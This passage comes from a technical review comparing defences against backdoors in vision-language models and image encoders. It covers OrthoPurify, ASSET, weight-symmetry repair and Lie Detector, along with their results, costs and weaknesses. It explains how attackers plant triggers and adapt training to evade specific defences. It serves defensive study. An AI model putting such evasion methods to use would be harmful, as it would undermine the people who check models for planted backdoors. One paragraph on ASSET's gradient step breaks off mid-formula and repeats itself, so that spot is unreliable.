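Which directions are removed matters more than how many. For BadNets, removing the three flagged directions took away 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and reduced the ASR to 0%. Removing three random directions from the same ten left an average ASR of 70.7%. But a model that kept only the flagged part of the update had a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on directions it shares with ordinary training.

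### Classifier defences on the same models

Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify with four defences adapted from ones for classifiers. Clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning each used 1,000 clean examples. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in the weights, and CLP removes channels that can amplify their input unusually strongly. The table gives the ASR when LLaVA-1.5 captions COCO images.

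| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 74.2% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Blended | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 51.8% | 0% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 81.6% | 26.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 50.6% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 0% |

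After repair with OrthoPurify, the ASR was also 0% for all six attacks on LLaVA's question answering, and on both tasks with Qwen3-VL. Each figure comes from 512 test images, so the true rates are probably below about 0.6%. The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

The older defences sometimes work, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell when they will. Fine-pruning nearly eliminated BadNets on LLaVA's captions but left its success rate at 96.9% on Qwen3-VL's. Clean fine-tuning removed the blended trigger from Qwen3-VL's answers to questions but cut accuracy from 83.6 to 8.7.

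To explain these failures, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update's energy in the flagged directions remained after each defence. All four adapted defences kept at least 93%, while OrthoPurify kept at most 17%. This measure favours OrthoPurify because it deletes those directions. It also doesn't predict the ASR, since fine-pruning almost stopped BadNets while leaving nearly all of the energy.

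The remaining energy may matter more if someone poisons the model again. After as few as 50 new poisoned examples, models repaired by fine-pruning or CLP returned to a high ASR, while the ASR of models repaired by OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. The older methods may therefore suppress a backdoor but leave its underlying structure in the model.

### How far OrthoPurify can be trusted

An attacker who knows the method can defeat its default setting. Yang and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that penalizes any part of the update outside the directions of clean training, which brings the principal angles below 50°. For penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.27, the ASR after the repair was still between 91.4% and 96.1%. Captions of clean images were no worse than without the penalty.

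Lowering the limit to 30° reduced the ASR to at most 25.0%, and 20° reduced it to 0%. At a penalty weight of 0.28, the backdoor failed without any defence. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't succeed, but this is true only if the defender uses the lower limit. Nobody can measure the ASR without knowing the trigger, so Yang and colleagues advise choosing the lowest limit that preserves performance on clean data. That would be a safer default than 50°, though they tested this attack only with a BadNets patch and image captions.

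The experiments also didn't test poisoning rates below 10%. The main ones poisoned 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning data, and a separate test covered rates from 10% to 100%. Several attacks kept a high ASR when the method examined only the three strongest directions of the update, so the backdoor isn't always among them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it might fall outside the top ten.

OrthoPurify also can't detect whether a model has a backdoor, because it flags some directions in clean models too. Removing them usually did no harm, and it raised the CIDEr score of a clean LLaVA from 125.2 to 133.1. But it lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 score from 71.0 to 66.9, so repairing every model as a precaution can make clean models worse at some tasks.

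The clean examples are easy to obtain. Eight were enough to reduce the ASR to 0%. Examples from a different dataset or task also achieved this, although for BadNets they lowered the caption score by up to about 10 points. The pre-trained weights can be harder to obtain. A defender can download them for LLaVA-1.5, but not for a model whose developer never released the projector from before fine-tuning.

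Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same weights in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*. They found that small changes disturb a backdoored projector much more than a clean one. Their method finds the output channels most sensitive to such changes and resets them to their pre-trained values, which they report reduces the ASR to near zero. Two of the researchers also worked on both CleanSight and OrthoPurify, so the three sets of results don't independently confirm one another.

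### When the backdoor is in the encoder

Yang and colleagues extended OrthoPurify beyond the projector. It reduced the ASR of BadNets and TrojVLM from 100% to 0%, whether the attacker had trained the image encoder and projector together or the whole model. They also tried it on BadVision, which alters only the CLIP encoder. The ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, close to the 2.7% false-alarm rate they measured on a clean model.

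The BadVision result depends on having the original encoder, because OrthoPurify finds the attacker's change by subtracting OpenAI's weights from the altered ones. A defender who has those weights can remove the whole change by using the original encoder instead. The repair is useful when someone has also trained the encoder for a legitimate purpose, as in the newer LLaVA models, because going back to the original would lose that training.

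If the published encoder already contains the backdoor, the subtraction removes all trace of it. Write the published weights as W_pre = C + B, where C is a clean encoder and B the attacker's change. Further training adds an update T, so the finished encoder is C + B + T, and

ΔW = (C + B + T) − (C + B) = T.

OrthoPurify then examines T, which contains only the later training. The clean reference doesn't help, because it starts from the same published weights and has the same B. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder stays frozen, so T is zero and there is nothing to examine. Resetting the projector's channels wouldn't change the encoder either.

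Defences that work during fine-tuning don't help against BadVision, because the victim's data is clean. Zhang and colleagues exclude this attack from CleanSight's threat model, since they assume the defender can compare the encoder with a trustworthy official copy. The signal CleanSight relies on might also be missing, because the language model may attend to BadVision's false features as it would to those of a real picture of the target.

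## Detectors meant to work across training losses

OrthoPurify can repair LLaVA's projector, but it does not detect a backdoor that was already in the encoder when the attacker published it. DECREE scans encoders but never runs the projector or the language model. A developer who builds on a downloaded encoder would need both, and perhaps a filter for the instruction data.

Three groups have proposed methods meant to work under several training losses. Pan and colleagues filter training data with ASSET. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a model after training. Lie Detector, by Wang and colleagues, compares models from two providers.

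### One method or several checks

A single detector that works across training losses would be useful because someone who downloads a model may have no reliable record of how its maker trained it. One product can also contain parts trained under different losses, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and an attacker needs a backdoor in only one of them.

Evidence also suggests that detectors designed for labelled data transfer badly to other settings. Pan and colleagues tested seven existing detectors outside the setting they were designed for. The six that could be adapted to unlabelled data each found less than 26% of the poisoned samples on average. Detectors that examine embeddings also did worse when the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network on poisoned data than when the victim trained one from scratch, because poisoned and clean images are harder to tell apart in the fine-tuned network.

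Running many checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, a clean model has a 14% chance of failing at least one. Most precautionary repairs lower accuracy a little, and these losses can add up too.

The argument for specialised checks is that each can use information available only in its own setting. Comparing hashes shows whether LLaVA-1.5's encoder is OpenAI's original and takes almost no computation. Local density exposes false captions in CLIP because of where CLIP's loss puts the poisoned images, but it fails on SSLBackdoor. Several checks are also harder to evade than one. BadVision's attacker trained the encoder to evade a search like DECREE's, and would have to do something similar for every other check a defender might run.

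All three methods require knowing the training loss, because each is a fixed procedure to which the defender must add a suitable loss. This weakens the argument for using them when a buyer doesn't know how the model was trained. Peng and colleagues reply that public models usually come with a description of their training. That is often true, but a buyer with such a description could also use it to choose a specialised check.

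### ASSET: lowering and raising the same loss

ASSET looks for poisoned samples in a training set. The defender needs a small set of clean images, 1,000 in the main experiments, and these don't need labels. They train a separate network, the detector, by repeating two steps:

1. Lower a loss on a batch from the clean set.
2. Raise the same loss on a batch from the suspect training set.

The clean images in the training set resemble those in the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. The poisoned images resemble nothing in the clean set, so only the second step affects them and their loss ends up high.

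For unlabelled data, Pan and colleagues use the variance of the detector's K output scores:

L_var = (1/K) · Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the average score. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of zero, and scores of 5, 2 and 2 have a variance of 2. Lowering this loss makes the detector indifferent between its outputs, and raising it makes the detector favour some of them. If the suspect data has labels, the defender uses cross-entropy in the second step, which separates the samples sooner. With ten classes, an indifferent detector has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so the clean images gather around that value.

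A short calculation shows why this simple version struggles at low poisoning rates. Let g_clean and g_poison be the average gradients of the loss on clean and poisoned samples, α the poisoning rate and η the step size. If both steps use the same loss and are small, their combined effect on the weights is

Suppose a fraction α of the training data is poisoned, and let g_clean and g_poison be the average loss gradients on clean and poisoned examples. If two models start from the same parameters and each takes one gradient descent step with learning rate η, one on clean data and the other on the poisoned mixture, the clean model's parameters minus the poisoned model's are −η · g_clean + η · [ (1 − α) · g_clean + α · g_poison ] = η · α · ( g_poison − g_clean ).

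The step is in the right direction because it raises the loss on poisoned samples and lowers it on clean ones, but its size is proportional to the poisoning rate α. At a rate of 1%, the step is a hundredth of what it would be if the suspect batch were entirely poisoned.

Training for longer doesn't solve this, because a large network can eventually memorise which images came from the clean set and which from the suspect set. It then gives every suspect image a high loss, poisoned or not. Attacks that take many epochs to work, such as CTRL, force the defender to train this long.

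### The nested version

Pan and colleagues deal with both problems by choosing the suspicious samples before raising their loss. For each pair of batches, they run a smaller version of the main optimization inside it.

The defender first trains an ordinary model on the poisoned data and uses its outputs as features. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then learns to answer 0 for images from the clean set and 1 for images from the suspect batch. Clean images appear on both sides, so their answers conflict. If poisoned and clean images don't overlap at all, an ideal network would give a clean image

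(1 − α) / (2 − α),

which is 47% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and give a poisoned image 100%. The real network is less exact, but it is too small to memorise individual images easily.

Only the images with the most confident answers go on to the second step of the main procedure. If 60% of them are poisoned, the combined step is 60 times larger than with a batch that is 1% poisoned. The selection threshold is strict because the selected group only has to be mostly poison, even if the selection misses some of the poison in the batch.

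ASSET instead sets the final threshold to miss as little poison as possible. It sets aside the half of the samples with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and flags every sample that is very unlikely under that curve. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the data. ASSET fits one curve rather than separate curves for clean and poisoned samples because, when poison is rare, a two-curve fit tends to split the clean samples between the curves.

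### What ASSET covers

Pan and colleagues tested 56 attack settings, covering training from scratch on labelled data, fine-tuning of pre-trained models, and encoders trained on unlabelled images with methods including SimCLR, BYOL and masked autoencoders. They report that ASSET was the only detector to work reliably in all 56.

On unlabelled data, the method's reported average detection rate is 69.3% higher than the best rival's. This must mean percentage points for the method to be useful, because a relative increase of 69.3% on a rate below 26% would give at most 44%. For fine-tuning, the corresponding lead is 33.2%.

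Some of the poison in the unlabelled tests did little harm. Attacks that reused triggers from supervised learning had an ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than chance, even when half of the target class carried the trigger. Detecting CTRL's poison matters more because it creates a working backdoor when only a tenth of the class is poisoned.

The theoretical argument for ASSET shows only that if no poisoned sample could have come from the clean distribution, some detector can separate the two without error. It doesn't show that ASSET will find that detector. It also doesn't apply to a backdoor like the birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions, which nobody planted and which are part of the ordinary data.

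Pan and colleagues leave CLIP out because its training also depends on text, and they don't test LLaVA-type models. ASSET therefore covers several kinds of image training but neither multimodal case, where an attacker can write false captions or responses.

Applying ASSET to web data would raise another problem, because a thousand clean images can represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not the subjects in 400 million captioned pictures. The first step would do little for a clean photograph of something missing from the clean set, so the detector might treat it as poison. Like every data filter, ASSET cannot help someone who receives only a finished model.

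### Repair through weight symmetry

Peng and colleagues' method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), starts from the model instead of the data. It relies on the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Averaging the original and reordered lists, however, can destroy what the network has learned.

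A small network shows how this can remove a backdoor. One hidden neuron outputs a value a, between 0 and 1, that measures how closely an image resembles a stop sign. Another outputs b, which measures the trigger. The score for "speed limit" is −2a + 4b, and the network classifies the sign as a speed limit if the score is positive. A clean stop sign (a = 1, b = 0) scores −2, and adding the trigger (b = 1) raises the score to 2.

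Swapping the two neurons changes none of these scores. Averaging the original weights with the swapped ones gives two identical neurons, each computing (a + b)/2 with an output weight of 1. The score becomes a + b, so the network misclassifies every stop sign. Training on clean stop signs can fix this by changing both output weights to −2, which returns the score of clean stop signs to −2. A stop sign with the trigger then scores −4. The training doesn't restore the old response to the trigger because none of the clean images contain it.

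The actual method connects the two versions by a curve. Let θ_A be the weights of the poisoned model and θ_B those of its reordered copy. A point on the curve is

γ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ_A + 2t(1 − t) · θ_M + t² · θ_B,

with t between 0 and 1. The defender keeps the endpoints fixed and trains only θ_M. At each step, they pick a random t and lower the ordinary training loss of the model γ(t) on clean data. For a classifier this loss is cross-entropy, for SimCLR it is SimCLR's loss, and for CLIP it is CLIP's.

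To make the copies as different as possible, the defender chooses the reordering that gives neurons in matching positions the least similar activations. After training the curve, they take the model at t = 0.4, which combines the three sets of weights in the proportions 36%, 48% and 16%. This model has a high loss on triggered images but has lost accuracy on clean ones.

The next stage recovers some of that accuracy. The defender reorders the new model's neurons to match the original as closely as possible, trains another curve between the two, and again takes the model at t = 0.4. The defender runs the whole procedure three times for classifiers, but two rounds with t = 0.25 are enough for encoders.

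Mode connectivity repair, an older method, draws the same kind of curve between the poisoned model and a slightly fine-tuned copy. The two models are so similar that the backdoor tends to survive along the whole curve. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, mode connectivity repair left an ASR of 99.0%, while TSC reduced it to 10.5%.

Peng and colleagues claim more for the theory behind TSC than it supports. They prove that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve, but the loss on triggered images need not rise with the bound, and the same result applies to clean images. The evidence that the backdoor disappears while most of the accuracy remains comes from the experiments.

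### What the repair achieves and what it costs

In the supervised tests, TSC used 5% of the training data as clean samples and reduced the ASR of every attack to below 15%, the threshold Peng and colleagues set for success. Most results were far lower, but Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, still had an ASR of 14.5% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. On ImageNet-100, removing a blended trigger cut accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

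The SimCLR tests allow a direct comparison between a general repair and a specialised one. The specialised repair, SSL-Cleanse, is designed for encoders trained on unlabelled images. It reconstructs a trigger, then trains the encoder to ignore it.

| BadEncoder attack: encoder data and task | No repair | SSL-Cleanse | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 photographs | 76.7% / 99.7% | 70.5% / 2.4% | 71.1% / 4.4% |
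| CIFAR-10, German traffic signs | 81.1% / 98.8% | 75.5% / 1.2% | 77.6% / 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 63.1% / 98.7% | 61.0% / 8.0% | 64.1% / 10.3% |
| ImageNet, STL-10 photographs | 94.9% / 99.0% | 88.7% / 1.7% | 87.0% / 3.1% |
| ImageNet, German traffic signs | 75.9% / 99.8% | 67.6% / 1.8% | 69.5% / 6.5% |
| ImageNet, house numbers | 72.6% / 99.2% | 68.0% / 8.0% | 66.4% / 3.6% |

Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the ASR. SSL-Cleanse, the specialised method, has the lower ASR in five of the six tests, and TSC has the higher accuracy in four. The two were also close against CTRL. On this evidence, a defender who knows that an encoder came from SimCLR gains little by choosing TSC. TSC's advantage is that it also runs on CLIP. Peng and colleagues didn't test SSL-Cleanse there because its unlearning step depends on SimCLR's training method.

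Repairs designed for labelled classifiers did much worse. Peng and colleagues applied two of them, I-BAU and SAU, to an encoder and the classifier on top of it. On STL-10, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and 21.5% with SAU. Both methods resemble adversarial training, which may have damaged the features that the encoder learned without labels.

For CLIP, the cost of TSC depends heavily on the task:

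| Task and type of classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, linear probe | 97.1% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| German traffic signs, linear probe | 82.4% | 72.4% | 99.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 86.4% | 79.3% | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| German traffic signs, zero-shot | 29.9% | 17.2% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, zero-shot | 70.0% | 41.6% | 99.4% | 1.3% |
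| Pascal VOC, zero-shot | 71.2% | 75.1% | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The backdoor almost disappears in every row, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 28 points. Peng and colleagues suspect the repair data caused the drop. They used all of MS COCO, about 120,000 everyday photographs with five captions each. Accuracy rose on Pascal VOC, which contains similar photographs. Traffic signs and the tiny CIFAR-10 images look different, so the model may have forgotten features it needed for them. A defender who tested the repaired model only on everyday photographs would miss this damage.

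In the CLIP test, the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with a SimCLR-based version of BadEncoder, not by adding false captions to CLIP's training data. The test shows that TSC can use CLIP's loss to repair a model, but TSC has not been tested on backdoors learned through that loss, or on LLaVA.

TSC doesn't first check whether a model is poisoned, so it lowers the accuracy of clean models too. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.4% for a clean ImageNet-100 classifier, and from 95.6% to 89.8% on STL-10 for a clean SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet-100. Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if its scan finds something suspicious, left the clean classifiers unchanged.

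TSC still worked against one attack designed to defeat it. The attacker used poisoned data to train a curve between the poisoned model and its reordered copy, so that the backdoor worked at every point along it. After TSC, the ASR was still below 10% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and below 7% for SimCLR encoders. A network has many possible reorderings, and the defender's curve, trained only on clean data, followed a different path from the attacker's. Peng and colleagues didn't run this attack on CLIP.

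### Lie Detector: comparing two providers' models

Lie Detector is for a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The customer gives two independent providers the same dataset, architecture, settings and type of training loss, and compares the models they return. If only one provider has planted a backdoor, some pattern should change the behaviour of that provider's model much more than the other's.

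Wang and colleagues search for the trigger as a mask and a pixel pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, using about 1,000 clean samples. They compare the models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among a set of images match between two networks. CKA compares these similarities rather than the features themselves because two good networks may store the same information in different neurons.

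Put the features that a network gives to n images into a table A with one row per image. Subtract the average row, and let K be the n × n table of dot products between the resulting rows. For two networks,

CKA = tr(K_1 · K_2) / ( ‖K_1‖ · ‖K_2‖ ),

where tr(K_1 · K_2) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

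Suppose each network gives an image just one number, and the images show a dog, a cat, a bus and a lorry:

| Network | Dog | Cat | Bus | Lorry | CKA with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Network 2, clean images | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Network 2, images with the trigger | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0 |

On clean images, the networks have different feature values, but both group the animals together and the vehicles together. The trigger moves all of network 2's features close to 5. Subtracting the average leaves small differences that group the dog with the bus and the cat with the lorry, which is unrelated to the grouping in network 1. If network 1 has no backdoor and its features stay the same, CKA drops from 1 to 0.

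The effect is less extreme in real networks. Wang and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.87 in the fourth layer of a ResNet-18 for clean models and 0.43 when a backdoor was involved. For CLIP, the values were 0.80 and 0.31. They use the fourth layer because the gap was much smaller in the first.

### The loss for each kind of training

The search combines the difference between the models with a term for the suspect model's output. It minimises

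λ_1 · (1 − CKA) + λ_2 · L_output + λ_3 · (size of the mask + size of the pattern),

and only L_output changes with the training paradigm:

- For a classifier, it is minus the cross-entropy for a label y.
- For a contrastive encoder, it is the similarity between the embedding of the altered image and that of its reference y.
- For LLaVA, it is the next-token loss on the attacker's target text.

The signs in the printed formula don't match the explanation. Wang and colleagues want a pattern that makes the models disagree, which means raising 1 − CKA, but minimising the whole expression with a positive λ_1 would lower it. The classifier term has a similar problem, because they describe y as the attacker's target, but minimising the negative cross-entropy drives the prediction away from y. That term makes sense if y is the image's true label, since the search then looks for any pattern that causes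 a wrong answer. These may be mistakes in the write-up and not in the code, but implementing the equations as printed would give a different method.

The LLaVA term has the expected sign, but it has a more serious problem. Computing it requires the attacker's target text, which a customer wouldn't know and couldn't find by trying every possible sentence. The method section doesn't give the source of this text. If the experiments used the true target text, the LLaVA results would measure detection by someone who already knows what the backdoor does.

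### The fine-tuning check

Clean models also have adversarial patterns that change their output, so finding such a pattern doesn't prove that a model is backdoored. To tell the difference, Wang and colleagues fine-tune each model they test on 10% of the clean dataset and measure the recovered pattern's ASR before and after. They call a model backdoored if the ASR drops by more than 20 percentage points. For example, a drop from 95% to 60% would indicate a backdoor, while a drop from 95% to 90% would suggest an ordinary adversarial pattern.

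The check reduced false alarms in their tests. For Shadowcast on LLaVA, the search alone detected 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. With the check, detection stayed at 90% and false alarms fell to zero.

But the rule assumes that clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, which is often untrue. Clean fine-tuning barely affected the BadNets patch in CLIP or TrojVLM in LLaVA-1.5, so both models would pass as clean under the 20-point rule. Lie Detector could still work in such cases, because a recovered pattern may fade faster than the attacker's real trigger, and stronger fine-tuning would also help. The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* would be harder to catch, because fine-tuning raises its ASR.

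### How strong the evidence for Lie Detector is

SEER, a detector for vision-language models, searches for the target text and the image trigger together. On LLaVA with COCO images, its reported detection rates are 95.0% and 92.5%, compared with 60% for DECREE. The table gives the share of backdoored models detected, then the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Model, dataset and attack | DECREE | SEER | Lie Detector |
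|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet, BadNets | 72.5% / 10% | 95.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet, BadCLIP | 45.0% / 20% | 87.5% / 10% | 90.0% / 5% |
| LLaVA, COCO, "TrojanVLM" | 60.0% / 40% | 80.0% / 15% | 95.0% / 5% |
| LLaVA, COCO, Shadowcast | 60.0% / 45% | 85.0% / 10% | 92.5% / 0% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k, "TrojanVLM" | 55.0% / 45% | 80.0% / 5% | 90.0% / 10% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k, Shadowcast | 45.0% / 35% | 80.0% / 10% | 90.0% / 5% |

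Wang and colleagues cite the VL-Trojan paper for the attack they call "TrojanVLM". Lie Detector found between 97.5% and 100% of the backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers.

DECREE is a poor comparison for the LLaVA rows because it examines an image encoder, which neither VL-Trojan nor Shadowcast has to change. SEER is a better comparison, and the gap between it and Lie Detector is much smaller. SEER matches Lie Detector on BadNets in CLIP and trails it by 7.5 to 15 points on LLaVA. SEER's results also contradict the claim that Lie Detector is the first method to detect backdoors effectively in multimodal language models.

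Even those gaps are uncertain, because each rate on CLIP and LLaVA comes from only 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack, so a 10-point difference amounts to one model. If a method detects nine of ten backdoored models, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The percentages also don't fit the counts. With ten models, a detection rate has to be a multiple of 10%, so 95.0% and 92.5% are impossible unless the rates are averages over several runs, which the table's caption doesn't mention. Two other detectors, TED and MM-BD, have detection rates of 10% to 15% on LLaVA, with false-alarm rates of 45% to 55%. This is considerably worse than guessing, since reversing their verdicts would catch at least 85% of the backdoored models, but Wang and colleagues describe it only as no better than guessing. These results suggest an error in how the experimenters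 adapted or scored the competing detectors.

The April 2025 version of the paper also overstates one of its results. The text reports 100% detection across six architectures, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but the accompanying table lists 90% for LLaVA, 80% for MiniGPT-4 and 90% for CLIP.

Shadowcast, at least in its published form, shouldn't be in the comparison, because it is targeted poisoning and has no trigger for the search to recover. Yet one table lists a 50 × 50 pixel trigger for it. Either Wang and colleagues added a trigger, and so tested a different attack, or the detector responded to some other difference between the models. The second possibility would be interesting, but nothing in the paper explains it.

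The attacks also used a high poisoning rate, 10% unless stated otherwise. That is far more than is needed to backdoor CLIP with false captions or to poison instruction data with VL-Trojan. A backdoor learned from less poisoned data might change the features less and cause a smaller drop in CKA.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the customer will check the models, and argue that this makes the method robust to adaptive attacks. But the assumption excludes such attacks from the test, so the results don't show whether the method would withstand them. An attacker who expected the comparison could add a training penalty that keeps CKA high on triggered images, much as BadVision's attacker trained against DECREE.

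### When both providers are compromised

Wang and colleagues say the comparison could find that both models are backdoored, but they report no test of this case. The search might still work if the providers planted different backdoors, because a trigger for one model would have little effect on the other.

A backdoor shared by both models is more dangerous, and it can arise without the providers cooperating. Both might download the same poisoned images from an old list of URLs, or follow LLaVA's recipe and start from the same public encoder. If that encoder has a backdoor, the trigger will change both models' features in much the same way, so comparing them will reveal little. The output term could still find the pattern, but the customer would then be relying on ordinary trigger inversion after paying for the training twice.
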